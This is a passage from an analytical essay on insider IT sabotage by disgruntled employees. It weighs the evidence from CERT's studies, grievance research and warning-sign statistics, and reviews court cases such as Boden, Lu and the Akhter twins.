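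The Quebec plant also had a six-month strike at the end of 1995, over fringe benefits. Quebec bans replacement workers, so nobody took the strikers' jobs, and tyres from the two comparison plants showed no significant rise in claims in those years. A grievance over benefits may not have been enough to raise claims, or the strikers may have had less to be bitter about when they returned.

Krueger and Mas call their evidence circumstantial and advise caution about applying it elsewhere, partly because the data became public only after the recall. They also cannot say what any worker did. Angry workers may have wrapped the steel belts with less care, inspectors may have let more bad tyres through, or people who despised each other may have stopped cooperating. All of this could happen without anyone wanting a tyre to fail, whereas IT sabotage requires an intent to harm. Even at Decatur, only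 about one in 400 of the tyres made in 1995 had come back under warranty with a separated tread by 2000. That figure is too low, but it still suggests that a workforce with good reason to be angry mostly went on making usable tyres.

### Different kinds of injustice

*Sabotage In The Workplace* (Ambrose, Seabright and Schminke, 2002) found that injustice was the most common cause of sabotage. People who felt disrespected were more likely to retaliate, while those who felt they had received too little were more likely to try to restore fairness. Saboteurs generally targeted the source of the injustice, and the sabotage was more severe when unfair outcomes, unfair procedures and disrespect combined.

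The case of the database expert, whose employer ignored her complaints and then demoted her, fits this well. But like CERT's files, research that starts from acts of sabotage leaves out people who suffered all three kinds of injustice and did nothing.

Surveys of a whole workforce include employees who did not commit sabotage. Skarlicki, van Jaarsveld and Walker (2008), in *Getting Even for Customer Mistreatment*, studied 358 customer service representatives. Those who were treated badly by customers were more likely to sabotage customers, even after allowing for how fairly their own organisation treated them. The strength of the link depended on the employee's "moral identity", which is roughly how much being a moral person matters to their self-image.

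*Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of staff at 18 fast food restaurants, fits the grievance theory less well. The amount of theft that employees saw was related to how fair they considered the company's procedures and how deviant they considered stealing, but not to how fair they thought their pay was, how respectfully the company treated them, or how satisfied they were with the job. This need not contradict Greenberg, because the company president in his study also explained how the company reached its decision. But it suggests that some of the complaints on CERT's list of unmet expectations may matter little.

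Surveys cannot always show whether the grievance came before the misconduct, because an employee who steals may decide afterwards that the company deserved it. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the unfairness in an experiment. In one experiment by Rick, John and Loewenstein, some participants earned 5 cents for each answer they claimed to have got right and others earned 25 cents. CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less* reported that when participants knew about both rates, those on 5 cents cheated more often, although each false claim earned them less. This is close to MERIT's idea of a gap between what people expect and what they get, but lying about a quiz is very different from deleting a company's files.

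### The critical path

Other research puts more weight on the insider's psychology than on how their employer treated them. In a two-year study for the Department of Defense in the late 1990s, former CIA psychiatrist Jerrold Post worked with Eric Shaw and Keven Ruby to examine insider threats to critical information systems. According to *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider*, a paper from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, they used interviews, earlier literature and case studies to identify a cluster of psychological characteristics that such insiders shared. Shaw later studied ten cases in depth and described a "critical pathway" to an attack.

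In 2015 Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, set out the model in four parts:

- personal predispositions, such as psychiatric disorders, poor social skills, earlier rule-breaking and contacts with criminals or adversaries
- stressors, which may be personal, professional or financial
- concerning behaviours at work
- problematic responses by the organisation, such as ignoring the behaviour or dismissing someone abruptly

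They argue that risk grows as these factors accumulate, in roughly this order. Of the first factor, they write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts."

The list closely resembles MERIT because the two models share a contributor. Shaw co-wrote the 2006 report with Band and colleagues and advised the MERIT team, so the models' agreement does not independently confirm either one. They differ mainly in emphasis. MERIT's first loop begins with an employee whose expectations grow under a lenient manager, while the critical path begins with problems he had before he was hired.

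The evidence for predispositions also comes largely from people who offended. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol, which does look high for government employees. But nine of the 24 drank more during their spying, so some of the drinking may have been a result of the crime. Some problems can also be counted twice in the model. Drinking, for example, is a predisposition if it appears before the job and a concerning behaviour if it appears during it, so one long-standing problem can look like two factors.

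Shaw and Sellers write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage against critical infrastructure systems. In the 2005 report, employers had fired or laid off only 16 of the 49 insiders before the attack. The 80% figure may come from different cases, but it makes dismissal before sabotage look much more common than the Insider Threat Study found.

They say that only a small minority of people with these personality traits or experiences go on to commit insider acts, and only after further stress. One of their examples is consistent with Greenberg's work. A company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring senior executives' communications, and several years later he hacked into its systems. He said he was motivated by the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him, but he said this after he was caught, when he had a reason to blame somebody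 else.

*Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, from the British security research centre CREST, traces the development of the critical pathway model over two decades. The model's developers have since turned it into a scoring method and begun to test it, but they accept that they have not yet fully validated it. In a pilot study, employees known to be good scored 14.8 on average, people referred for investigation 27.0, and known offenders 51.7.

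This is the kind of comparison CERT lacked, and the scores differ in the expected direction. But the offenders' scores came from archived cases, and investigators had presumably searched those people's lives more thoroughly than anyone had searched the lives of the good employees, which could explain some of the gap. The developers also found that individuals' scores rose as an attack approached. Interpreting a rising score would also require following people whose scores rose and then fell again without incident. The developers say that growing disgruntlement is typical of only some insiders.

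### How to tell the two apart

If treatment matters, the same people should behave worse after a badly handled loss. They apparently did at Plant B in Greenberg's study, where the theft rate more than doubled during the ten-week pay cut and came back down afterwards. Stable personality traits can't explain a temporary rise like that. The company cut everyone's pay, so the loss cannot have been a punishment for being difficult, whereas in CERT's cases it often was.

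If personality matters, people who suffer the same loss should respond differently according to traits measured beforehand. A little evidence supports this too. CU Times' *Turning to Ethics to Prevent Employee Theft* (2002) described a study in which Greenberg asked 270 customer service employees to stay an hour late for a survey and take $2 in pennies as payment. Those who had shown a less developed sense of morality in an earlier survey were more likely to take too much, though by no more than 10 cents. Those who had gone through the company's ethics programme stole less.

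Ordinary workplace data often fit both explanations. Chen and Sandino found that employees stole less from retailers that paid higher wages. According to Brightmine's *Higher Wages Could Mean Lower Employee Theft, Study Says*, they suggested that better-paid staff may be happier and less willing to risk their jobs, or that higher pay may attract more honest people.

The cleanest way to study IT sabotage would be to follow employees until some of them attack, but attacks are too rare. If one privileged user in 10,000 committed sabotage each year, and a badly explained loss doubled that rate, researchers would need to follow about 235,000 people with such a loss and as many without one for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. These figures are only illustrative, because the true rate is unknown.

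An easier method is to start with known saboteurs and compare each with a few colleagues in the same job. Researchers would use only records written before the attack, such as performance reviews and disciplinary notes, and the people judging them would not know which employee was the saboteur. This would address both hindsight bias and the lack of a comparison group. Researchers for the Insider Threat Study spoke to representatives of 25 of the victim organisations, so they could at least have asked for such records, although privacy rules might have prevented some companies from sharing them.

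Comparing a saboteur with his own teammates would still miss the effect of anything the employer had done to the whole team. If every administrator had lost a bonus, the loss could have driven one of them to sabotage without showing up in the comparison. The study would also need similar teams at companies where administrators had kept their bonuses.

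## Can the warning signs identify a saboteur beforehand?

Warning signs alone can rarely identify a saboteur. Most of the 49 insiders had worried someone before they attacked, but usually through conduct that is common in any large workplace, such as lateness, quarrels and poor work. An employer that used such conduct to identify saboteurs would be wrong about nearly everyone it picked.

### What other people could see

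Keeney and colleagues reported several kinds of sign. The numbers of people in this table are the ones that best fit their percentages.

| Before the attack | Published share | People |
|---|---|---|
| The insider's conduct concerned someone | 80% | 39 of 49 |
| Someone at work noticed that conduct | 97% | 38 of the 39 |
| The conduct had consequences | 74% | 29 of the 39 |
| The insider voiced a grievance, negative feelings or a wish to do harm | 58% | 26 of 45 |
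| The planning was noticeable | 37% | 18 of 49 |
| Others knew something of the plans, intentions or activities | 31% | 14 of 45 |
| The insider made a direct threat | 20% | 9 of 45 |

Employers had often imposed consequences for the conduct, in about 29 cases, but Keeney and colleagues do not say what these were. Only 13 insiders are known to have had a disciplinary record, so many of the consequences were probably informal. These managers knew they had a difficult employee, but they could not have known from a run of late arrivals that he would later delete a database.

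Fewer people knew about the attack itself. Coworkers knew something in nine of the 14 cases, friends in three, relatives in two, and someone involved in the incident in two. A reporting scheme at work might have reached the coworkers, but probably not the friends and relatives. Even if every coworker who knew something had come forward, employers would have been warned in only about one in five of all cases.

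All nine insiders who made threats made them to people the attack did not affect, and only one also threatened his target. The support technician who later deleted his employer's billing system wrote to a coworker that he might end up "pummeling" the company's owner. He also told a relative and a former coworker by email that he meant to harm the company.

### The network manager

One man joined his company as a network engineer and became network manager within a few months. His coworkers noticed that he left work without telling anyone, and that he went home when the managers had left early or were out of town. He set up a webcam in the computer room, watched his coworkers from home, and phoned them to report what he had seen. There were rumours that he was taking office equipment, and at least once he showed a coworker an item he planned to take.

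Company representatives told the researchers that his coworkers had considered most of this typical of an average "weird tech guy". The coworkers also hesitated to report him because they feared losing their own jobs after recent changes in management and staffing.

After he left, the company discovered that he still had some of its equipment and stopped payment on his severance cheque. He angrily phoned a coworker and said he had backdoors into the network and would use them to take it down. The coworker did not report the threat, and managers learned of it only in the study's conference call, long after the attack.

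He was spying on his colleagues and apparently stealing, which was reason enough to discipline him, but plenty of people who behave badly at work never attack a network. The phone call was far more useful because it gave the target, the method and the reason. The company could have started looking for backdoors that day. But he no longer worked there by then, so his managers could not have learned of his plan by watching him and needed the coworker to tell them.

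### Too many innocent people

To judge how well a warning sign identifies saboteurs, we need to know how many innocent people also show it and what share of privileged users commit sabotage in a year (the base rate). Nobody has measured either, so the figures below are assumptions, except for the 80% from the 2005 report.

Suppose there are 10,000 privileged users, one of whom commits sabotage each year. Suppose also that 80% of saboteurs and 10% of everyone else show concerning conduct.

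| | Saboteurs | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Show concerning conduct | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| Do not show it | 0.2 | 8,999 |
| Total | 1 | 9,999 |

An employer that flagged everyone with concerning conduct would flag about 1,000 people to find 0.8 of a saboteur. Each flagged person would have about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being the saboteur. The general rule is:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of saboteurs who show it ÷ share of others who show it)

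Before the sign is observed, the odds that an employee is a saboteur are 1 to 9,999. The sign multiplies those odds by 80 ÷ 10, or eight, raising them to 8 to 9,999. The sign is informative, but an employee who shows it is still very unlikely to be a saboteur.

For a flagged employee to be as likely a saboteur as not, the employer would have to flag an average of no more than 0.8 innocent people out of 9,999, a false-alarm rate of about 0.008%. Any definition of "concerning conduct" that includes lateness would produce a far higher rate. Software that judged every user on each of 250 working days would have to raise no more than about one false alarm in three million judgements.

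Changing the assumptions does not help much. If sabotage were ten times as common, a flagged person would still have less than a 1% chance of being a saboteur. If 30% of innocent staff were late, quarrelsome or bad at their jobs in a given year, the employer would flag 3,000 people. Hindsight may also have inflated the 80%.

Most of the victim organizations in the 2005 report were small or medium-sized. Under the first set of assumptions, such a company with 100 privileged users would flag ten people every year and have one saboteur in a century.

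*Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis*, by Flynn, Clark and other CERT researchers, compares CERT's finding that 30% of saboteurs had an arrest record with a 2011 study's finding that 30% of all American adults have been arrested by the age of 23. If saboteurs are no more likely than other people to have an arrest record, an arrest record does not help identify them. The paper concludes that the data do not support checking arrest records before hiring or promoting someone.

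Their comparison is rough. Nearly all the saboteurs were men, who are arrested more often than women, but people in skilled jobs probably have fewer arrests than the average adult. Flynn and colleagues had not yet gathered baseline figures for the other features of their cases.

### Specific signs and combined signs

A sign that few innocent people show can be much more useful, even if most saboteurs don't show it. About 20% of the insiders in the 2005 report attacked through an account they had created without authorisation. Suppose that one innocent privileged user in 1,000 has an account that nobody can explain. An audit of 10,000 privileged users, including one saboteur, would then flag about ten innocent people and have a 20% chance of flagging the saboteur. Each person flagged would have about a 1 in 50 chance of being the saboteur, which is 25 times the chance for someone flagged for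 concerning conduct, but the audit would miss four saboteurs out of five.

One in 1,000 is optimistic for a company with poor records, which may have many forgotten accounts. Still, an odd account is easy to check. One insider opened remote-access accounts in three managers' names. Someone could have asked the managers whether they used the accounts, then closed them, without accusing anybody. There is no equally simple way to find out whether a sullen programmer intends harm.

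Threats can be specific in the same way. Many people say they hate their employer, but few say they have backdoors and will use them to bring down the network.

Some technical warning signs are not specific to saboteurs. The technical precursors that Moore and colleagues list include backdoor accounts and hacking tools, but also inappropriate internet use at work and failure to document software. Most IT departments could probably find examples of the last two on any day.

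Combining several weak signs would identify a saboteur more reliably if the signs were independent, because their effects would multiply. Two signs as strong as concerning conduct would raise the odds 64-fold, giving a person who showed both about a 1 in 160 chance of being the saboteur. A person with five such signs would be more likely than not to be the saboteur.

But the signs are rarely independent. Someone whose marriage is breaking up may arrive late, snap at a colleague, miss a deadline and log in at midnight to catch up, all in the same week. Suppose half of innocent people who show one of these signs also show a second, compared with 80% of saboteurs. The second sign then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the chance that someone who shows both is a saboteur is about 1 in 780.

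Some signs also cause others. A quarrel may lead to a reprimand, and the reprimand to an angry email, so an employer who counts these as three signs is counting one dispute three times. A second sign helps most when it is something ordinary trouble at work would not produce, such as an unexplained account in someone else's name.

### Attempts to detect sabotage

In 2005 Keeney and colleagues described the available tools for spotting unusual computer activity as expensive and "only minimally effective". They expected that, for the foreseeable future, organisations would do better by having people review what automated logging had flagged.

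CERT's Insider Threat Center later published a detection rule in *Insider Threat Control* (2011), written for the software that many organisations use to collect logs from all their systems and raise alerts. The rule raises an alert when a named user connects to any machine between 5 p.m. and 8 a.m. through SSH, Telnet or Remote Desktop, which are common tools for controlling a computer remotely.

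The researchers based it on 123 sabotage cases. Of the attacks whose time was known, 58% took place outside working hours, and of those whose location was known, 66% were remote. The researchers' database did not record which tools the insiders had used, so they chose the three tools after interviewing some of the perpetrators and studying the cases more closely.

The researchers warned against applying the rule to all privileged users, because system administrators often log in at night to do their jobs and the rule would produce "inordinate false positives". They therefore wanted employers to use personnel records to choose whom to watch. This brings back the original difficulty, because the employer would choose people by their concerning conduct and then look for something that many innocent administrators do.

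The rule would also miss many attacks. Of the 17 cases in which Flynn and colleagues knew both the time and the place, nine (53%) were remote and outside the insider's normal hours. If 53% of innocent administrators also worked remotely outside their normal hours, an alert would not help identify a saboteur. The 53% figure is uncertain because it comes from so few cases. Flynn and colleagues also acknowledge that their data had not passed a test of whether different researchers would record the same answers from the same file.

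The CERT Insider Threat Center presents the rule as a way to detect possible precursors, but its figures describe the attacks themselves. An alert may therefore come after the damage has started. It can still help if someone is available to read it and can cut the connection.

Their example is the software engineer who kept a remote connection open through his dismissal. According to the paper, he ran an automated manufacturing system, was dismissed for poor performance, and was drunk when he deleted the files the next day. The researchers write that the rule would have alerted the company to his VPN connection from the Monday evening onwards. But they had left VPN traffic out of the rule because a VPN connection is not suspicious by itself. The rule would have alerted the company only if he had used one of the three remote-control tools. Even then, the early alerts would have shown an engineer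 connecting to the company he still worked for. Closing his connection when he lost his job would have prevented the attack without any alert.

CERT installed the rule on a commercial log-monitoring product, but the paper gives no count of correct and false alarms. The rule's usefulness in practice is therefore unknown.

Other CERT researchers, Claycomb, Huth and colleagues, examined how much warning there had been in *Identifying indicators of insider threats* (2013). They built a timeline of each sabotage case, marked when planning started and when the damage began, and measured the time between the key events. Four of the five had worked on a preliminary study, *Chronological Examination of Insider Threat Sabotage* (Claycomb, Huth and colleagues, 2012).

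In nearly 71% of the cases in the 2013 study, the insider did nothing observably malicious before the attack or started less than a day before it. Most of the events before an attack, especially the early ones, were behavioural. Nearly a third of the technical events involved installing software, which is a routine part of an administrator's job.

Employers may have months to notice bad conduct, but it is a poor guide to who will attack. Malicious acts on a computer are a much better guide, but they often come only hours before the damage. Some of the 71% may have done things their employers failed to record, so better logs might give earlier warning in some cases.

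The figure can be true even though 87% of the insiders in the MERIT cases left technical precursors that their organisations missed. Some precursors, such as undocumented software, need not be malicious, and others, such as a former employee logging in, may come minutes before the attack. CERT also chose the MERIT cases because their files were detailed.

Most early signs are behavioural, so another possibility is to look for them in what employees write. Michael and Eloff (2020), in *Discovering "Insider IT Sabotage" based on human behaviour*, focus on disgruntled employees who do harm through email, and hold that the events leading up to such an attack are not technical. In the 2005 report, however, 92% of the insiders who voiced negative feelings did so aloud and only 12% by email. A perfect email scanner would have found about three of those 26 people. Staff now type much of what they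 once said aloud, so a scanner might find more saboteurs today, but it would also flag many more people who were only complaining.

Leaving a job is a sign that employers can observe with certainty. In 57% of the cases where Flynn and colleagues had the dates, the attack began within 60 days before or after the insider left or gave notice. Of 28 insiders with a known leaving date, eight began their attack that day, 15 afterwards and five before. If a tenth of the 10,000 privileged users left each year, the employer would be watching 1,000 people and could expect at most 0.57 saboteurs among them. Leaving is therefore no better than concerning conduct at identifying a saboteur, but an employer can check the accounts of everyone who leaves without treating any of them as a suspect.

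### The cost of suspecting the wrong people

Flynn and colleagues warn that extra monitoring may make loyal employees feel distrusted and disrespected, but also suggest that it could deter sabotage if employees know about it. In the example with 10,000 privileged users, about 1,000 innocent people would come under suspicion every year. If this drove one in 1,250 of them to sabotage, the scheme would create as many saboteurs as it could ever catch.

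Suspicion could itself provoke sabotage, since in CERT's account sanctions can deepen an employee's resentment. It is unclear whether suspicion would have that effect on even one person in 1,250, but the benefit of acting on the warning signs is so small that a rare side effect could cancel it.

Moore and colleagues list panic attacks and seizure disorders among the signs of personal predispositions, and dress code violations among the behavioural precursors. An employer who used these as a checklist would watch some people more closely because they were ill or had broken the dress code.

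How much an innocent person suffers depends on what the employer does next. Asking an employee how he is coping after a demotion does little harm if he was never a threat. Secret surveillance or a suspension can damage his career and give him a new grievance. Keeney and colleagues recommend a set procedure for employees who have had a setback at work, partly so that nobody feels singled out.

Suspecting someone beforehand can also mislead investigators. One insider framed a supervisor with a forged log entry. If the company had already been watching that supervisor, investigators would have had another reason to believe the forgery.

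## Do later cases follow the same pattern?

Most sabotage cases that came to light after the 2005 report seem to follow the same pattern, in which a technical employee with wide access suffers a setback at work and then attacks the employer's systems. There is less independent evidence for this pattern than one would expect from the number of later publications, because the two sector reports of 2008 reuse many of the same sabotage cases and CERT's database has grown largely by adding other kinds of offence.

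### The 2008 sector reports

The sector reports cover every kind of insider crime, not only sabotage. The table compares figures for IT and telecommunications (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore) and government (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues) with those for the 49 saboteurs (Keeney and colleagues).

| | Sabotage, all sectors | IT and telecommunications | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents involving sabotage | 49 of 49 | 30 of 52 | 12 of 36 |
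| Had left the organisation | 59% | 47% | 10% |
| Held a technical post | 86% | 63% | 26% |
| Were men | 96% | 91% | 50% |
| Had an arrest record | 30% | 38% | 31% |
| Acted after a specific event | 92% | 73% | 56% |
| Wanted revenge, at least in part | 84% | 56% | 24% |
| Had worried others by their conduct | 80% | 55% | 43% |
| Seemed disgruntled to others | 57% | 32% | 21% |
| Attacked only by remote access | 56% | 43% | 18% |
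| Did not consider how severe the consequences might be | 85% | 85% | 82% |

Most of the figures fall as the share of sabotage cases falls. Half of the insiders in the government column are women and revenge is unusual, but these figures don't describe saboteurs specifically. Most of these insiders were clerks, typists and customer service staff, and many of them were selling driving licences or cancelling people's bills for a fee.

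Two rows barely change. Arrest records were about as common among fraudsters as among saboteurs, which is another reason not to treat them as a sign of sabotage. The last row is similar in all three reports, but Kowalski, Conway and colleagues write that 82% of the government insiders *claimed* not to have thought about the consequences. That wording supports the suspicion that the 85% in the 2005 report also rests on what defendants said after their arrest.

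The sabotage cases in the IT report must be largely the same as those in the 2005 report. Keeney and colleagues had 31 victims in the IT sector, and Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore had 30 incidents involving sabotage. The government report has 12 sabotage cases, compared with eight from that sector in the 2005 report, so perhaps four are new.

About 32 of the 57 insiders in the IT report held a grievance. If the roughly 30 saboteurs among the 57 held one as often as the 49 insiders in the sabotage study did, about 26 of the 32 were saboteurs. That would leave about six people with a grievance among the other 27 insiders, who committed fraud or theft, which is fewer than one in four.

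This is the closest the Insider Threat Study comes to a comparison group, and it suggests that grievances are linked to sabotage in particular rather than to insider crime in general. But the definition of sabotage requires an intent to harm, so most angry offenders would fall into the sabotage group anyway.

The government cases follow a similar pattern. About nine of those insiders acted out of revenge, and eight of them committed sabotage, including two who also committed theft. Everyone who acted for money committed fraud. Revenge was therefore a motive in about eight of the 12 sabotage cases, a lower share than the 84% in the 2005 report. With so few cases, though, the shares would have been about the same if two more of the 12 insiders had acted out of revenge.

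Sabotage was not the costliest crime either. About 12 organisations in the IT report lost more than $400,000, and people in non-technical jobs caused about nine of those losses. One employee of a company that processed health insurance claims helped divert nearly $20 million.

### Saboteurs without the usual grievance

Several cases in the sector reports don't follow the path from disappointment at work to revenge on the employer. In one, a federal claims representative had quarrelled with the administrator of an online chat room, who banned him. He used a coworker's computer to record her as dead in a government database, and she found out when a bank refused to accept that she was alive. Investigators identified him because he had boasted in a chat that he could do this and posted a threat against her with a picture of himself. He got a year's probation and had to pay $700.

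This counts as sabotage because he used his employer's computers to harm a particular person. But he had no known quarrel with his employer and did not have a technical job. He also needed no hidden access, since changing such records was part of his work. A manager looking for discontent at work would have had no reason to notice him.

Another insider, who worked for a large telecommunications company, one night shut down the system that tells emergency operators where a 911 call is coming from. He hoped to "save the day" and impress his new supervisor. He also used a contractor's badge to get into two places and steal 55 backup tapes. Most areas switched to regional systems, but some had no backup. The damage came to more than $200,000. The loss and the setting match a case in the 2005 report, in which a contractor deleted software in a network operations centre, so the two accounts may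 describe the same incident.

The 2008 report on IT and telecommunications gives more detail on the sole system administrator who resigned without warning and withheld the passwords. His "financial demands" were for his last two days' pay. He had also changed a setting so that nobody could reach the company's website. The company could not use its own systems for two days, and then it paid him. He destroyed nothing and hid nothing. The company's mistake was to let one person hold all the known access paths, and MERIT's stock of unknown paths played no part.

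Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore found that 4% of the IT sector's insiders, probably two people, aimed to gain or keep leverage in their positions. Similarly, the webmaster may have planted a logic bomb to frighten his managers out of dismissing him.

A fifth case only partly fits the pattern. A network administrator who had built his company's email server was disgruntled, but he left because another firm offered him much more money. Company policy let him keep his email account, and he used it to crash the server. When his former employer asked him to help repair it, he installed a modem that later let him read executives' email, send staff the details of one another's bonuses and disciplinary cases, and pass bid information to competitors. The company went out of business and estimated the damage at more than $7 million. Its own estimate is weak evidence that he caused the failure, but the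 case shows that an employee who resigns for a better job can be as dangerous as one who is dismissed.

Kowalski, Conway and colleagues also explain how an insider was found to have forged a log entry to frame his supervisor, which the 2005 report left open. The agency had put the supervisor on leave despite his protests of innocence. Suspicion turned to the insider, the network administrator, only when he began to behave oddly and someone traced items stolen from the office to him. An outside specialist then found that the logic bomb had arrived on the system while the supervisor was away.

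### CERT's growing database

CERT kept collecting cases after the joint study ended. Its collection had grown from the original 149 to more than 700 by 2012, according to the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Fourth Edition* (2012), published by the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon to which CERT belongs. The fifth edition (Collins, Theis and colleagues, 2016) drew on more than 1,000 cases, and the seventh (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) on more than 3,000.

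The later collection is 20 times as large, which ought to make its figures firmer, but it also includes different kinds of cases. The 2005 report counted only insiders who misused their access on purpose. Gardner and colleagues also count people who cause harm by accident, and their definition of an insider threat includes workplace violence.

The rule for including a case has also changed. Everyone in the database has been found guilty or liable in court, whereas the 2005 report included people such as the city employee who deleted files and resigned without facing charges. CERT's researchers were already applying a strict rule when the collection had 700 cases, as they explain in the book appendix *Insider Threat Database Structure*.

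The mix of industries among the victims is different too. Information and telecommunications companies made up 63% of the victims in the 2005 report. In the 2021 database, IT companies make up 6.5%, finance and insurance 28%, and public administration 20%.

Figures from such collections can't be compared directly, as the count of disgruntled insiders shows. Gardner and colleagues list disgruntlement as a concerning behaviour in 57 incidents, less than 2% of more than 3,000 cases. Even as a share of only the 1,314 incidents they sorted by type, it would be about 4%, compared with 57% of the saboteurs in the 2005 report. The share is lower because the database holds a great deal of fraud and theft, not because insiders have become content. The culprit's mood has little relevance in a court file on fraud, and the most common concerning behaviour on the list is going to work for a competitor,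 which is typical of people who steal information.

The most common stressful event was dismissal (375 incidents), followed by resignation (245), a change of position within the organisation (55), a merger or acquisition (43) and financial problems (33). These numbers cover all kinds of crime, not only sabotage, but job loss was also the leading trigger in the 2005 report.

The second list covers methods of sabotage. Insiders modified critical data in 135 incidents and deleted it in 91. They blocked access to a service in 79, inserted malicious code in 42 and manipulated other people in 35. This is consistent with the earlier finding that most saboteurs used simple methods, but some of those who modified data may have been committing fraud rather than sabotage.

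CERT's summary of sabotage has become simpler than its evidence. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020), a set of slides for practitioners, gives one motive for IT sabotage, "revenge for a perceived injustice". That describes most of the 49 cases, but not those of the chat room user, the would-be hero and the man who wanted two days' pay.

### How much never reaches a court

The database's rule for including cases matters more as the database grows. iTnews' *Rogue staff favour IT sabotage* reported a talk in Canberra by Dawn Cappelli, who worked on both the 2005 report and MERIT. She said that organisations handled three quarters of insider attacks internally, often by dismissing the person quietly to avoid publicity. If that is right, a database of court cases can include at most a quarter of the attacks, probably the more damaging ones.

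Surveys avoid this problem because a company can admit to an attack without naming anyone. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, a paper from the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, cites a survey of data breaches by the accountancy firm PwC. About 6% of the 662 respondents, or roughly 40 organisations, reported at least one case of sabotage of systems or data. That is nearly as many victims as Keeney and colleagues found in seven years of American records. The survey answers are unverified, and some respondents may have blamed an insider for an ordinary fault. Even so, the result suggests that prosecuted sabotage is a small part of the total.

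CPNI also collects cases. It sorts most misuse of IT into five groups: help for outside intruders, removal of sensitive information, illegal searches and corruption of processes, system sabotage, and fraud. The US reports have no category equivalent to the first, so the British and American shares of cases in each category would not be comparable even if both bodies published them. Cappelli told the Canberra audience that workshops in Australia had suggested patterns broadly similar to the American ones.

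### Four prosecutions

Individual court cases are more useful for learning how later attacks worked than for estimating how common each kind is. The original study's selection problem is worse among well-known cases, because reporters and prosecutors are drawn to spectacular damage.

The table includes Vitek Boden, whom an Australian court jailed in 2001. His case dates from the same period as the study's 49 cases, but it is independent of them because the study covered only the United States. The second column describes the administrator with the disappointing bonus in CERT's 2008 note, on the assumption that he is Roger Duronio of UBS PaineWebber.

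| | Vitek Boden | Roger Duronio | Davis Lu | Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical post | Yes, supervised installation of a control system | Yes, system administrator | Yes, software developer | Yes, IT staff at a government contractor |
| Privileged access | Yes, to the control system | Yes | Yes, reduced in 2018 | Yes, to clients' databases |
| Trigger | Council rejected his job application | Smaller bonus than expected | Loss of duties and access | Dismissal |
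| Preparation | Had the control software and a radio | Planted a logic bomb | Planted code while employed | No sign of any |
| Route in | Radio link from his car | Company's system for distributing software | Code already on the network | Muneeb's account, still open |
| Discovery or main evidence | Pumps and alarms failed | Servers failed | Staff could not log in | Recorded conversation |
| Harm | 264,000 gallons of raw sewage released | 10 billion files deleted | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | About 96 databases deleted |
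| Sentence | Two years | 97 months | Four years | Sohaib faced up to 21 years |

The cases closely fit the 2005 findings on the first three points. All the insiders held technical posts with privileged access, and all reacted to a setback at work. The cases look more extreme on preparation and punishment. In three of the four, the insider had equipped himself in advance, while 27% of the 49 insiders in the 2005 study made technical preparations. The prison sentences in the first three cases run from 24 to 97 months, while no more than 18 of the 49 went to prison, for an average of a year. The cases probably differ in both ways because they are famous, and logic bombs and long sentences make news.

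Boden's case also fits the pattern of an unmet expectation. He had worked on the control system for a sewer network with about 150 pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, and then applied to the council for a job. After it turned him down, the pumps stopped responding and sewage ran into parks and rivers. The council at first blamed malfunctions. Police found that he could control the pumps from his car with a laptop and a radio from his former employer.

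### Davis Lu's kill switch

In 2025 a US court sentenced Lu, a developer, to four years in prison for planting "kill switch" code. He joined the company in November 2007 and began to sabotage its network after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access, according to SecurityWeek's *Developer Who Hacked Former Employer's Systems Sentenced to Prison*. The court papers did not name his employer, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) cited a local report that it was Eaton, a power management company.

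His case matches MERIT most closely among the later cases. He was a long-serving employee who lost control over systems he was used to, and his attack followed a year or more of technical preparation. TechNadu's *Chinese National Sentenced to Four Years for Kill-Switch Code Deployment* reports that he wrote endless loops that used up the servers' resources and deleted coworkers' profiles. His kill switch locked other employees out once the company disabled his account. Galeotti, the acting assistant attorney general, put the damage at hundreds of thousands of dollars in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*.

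Timothy Lloyd's time bomb at Omega Engineering was set to go off on a particular date, so closing his account had no effect on it. Closing Lu's account triggered his code, so removing his access the minute he left would have caused the damage sooner. Only someone who found the code first could have prevented it.

Lu left the company in October 2019, police arrested him in April 2021, and a jury convicted him in March 2025. CERT adds a case only after a court has reached a finding, so its database would have lacked an attack of this kind for more than five years. Any count of recent methods drawn from the database is therefore out of date when it appears.

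### The Akhter twins

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, a Washington company that supplies software to more than 45 federal offices and stores data for some of them. The company dismissed both in one online meeting on 18 February 2025. The two then locked and deleted about 96 databases, including case files and software for handling freedom of information requests, according to Inquisitr's *Man Convicted of Wiping 96 Government Databases After Being Fired* (2026). In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and illegal possession of a firearm. His maximum sentence of 21 years is a poor guide to how seriously courts take sabotage, because it includes the firearm charge. The judge was due to sentence him on 9 September 2026.

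Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* reports that the company locked Sohaib out of its systems but forgot Muneeb. Within six minutes, Muneeb had shut other users out of a database and begun deleting it. Information Age's *Double trouble* reports that he was on the network for 56 minutes.

The twins' case is unusually close to a controlled comparison. They had the same employer, lost their jobs in the same call and had similar criminal records. They shared a grievance and, the jury decided, a plan. The twin whose account still worked did the damage. The case shows how much depended on one open account, though not that grievance was irrelevant. Keeney and colleagues had found the same lapse in about 13 of their 49 cases.

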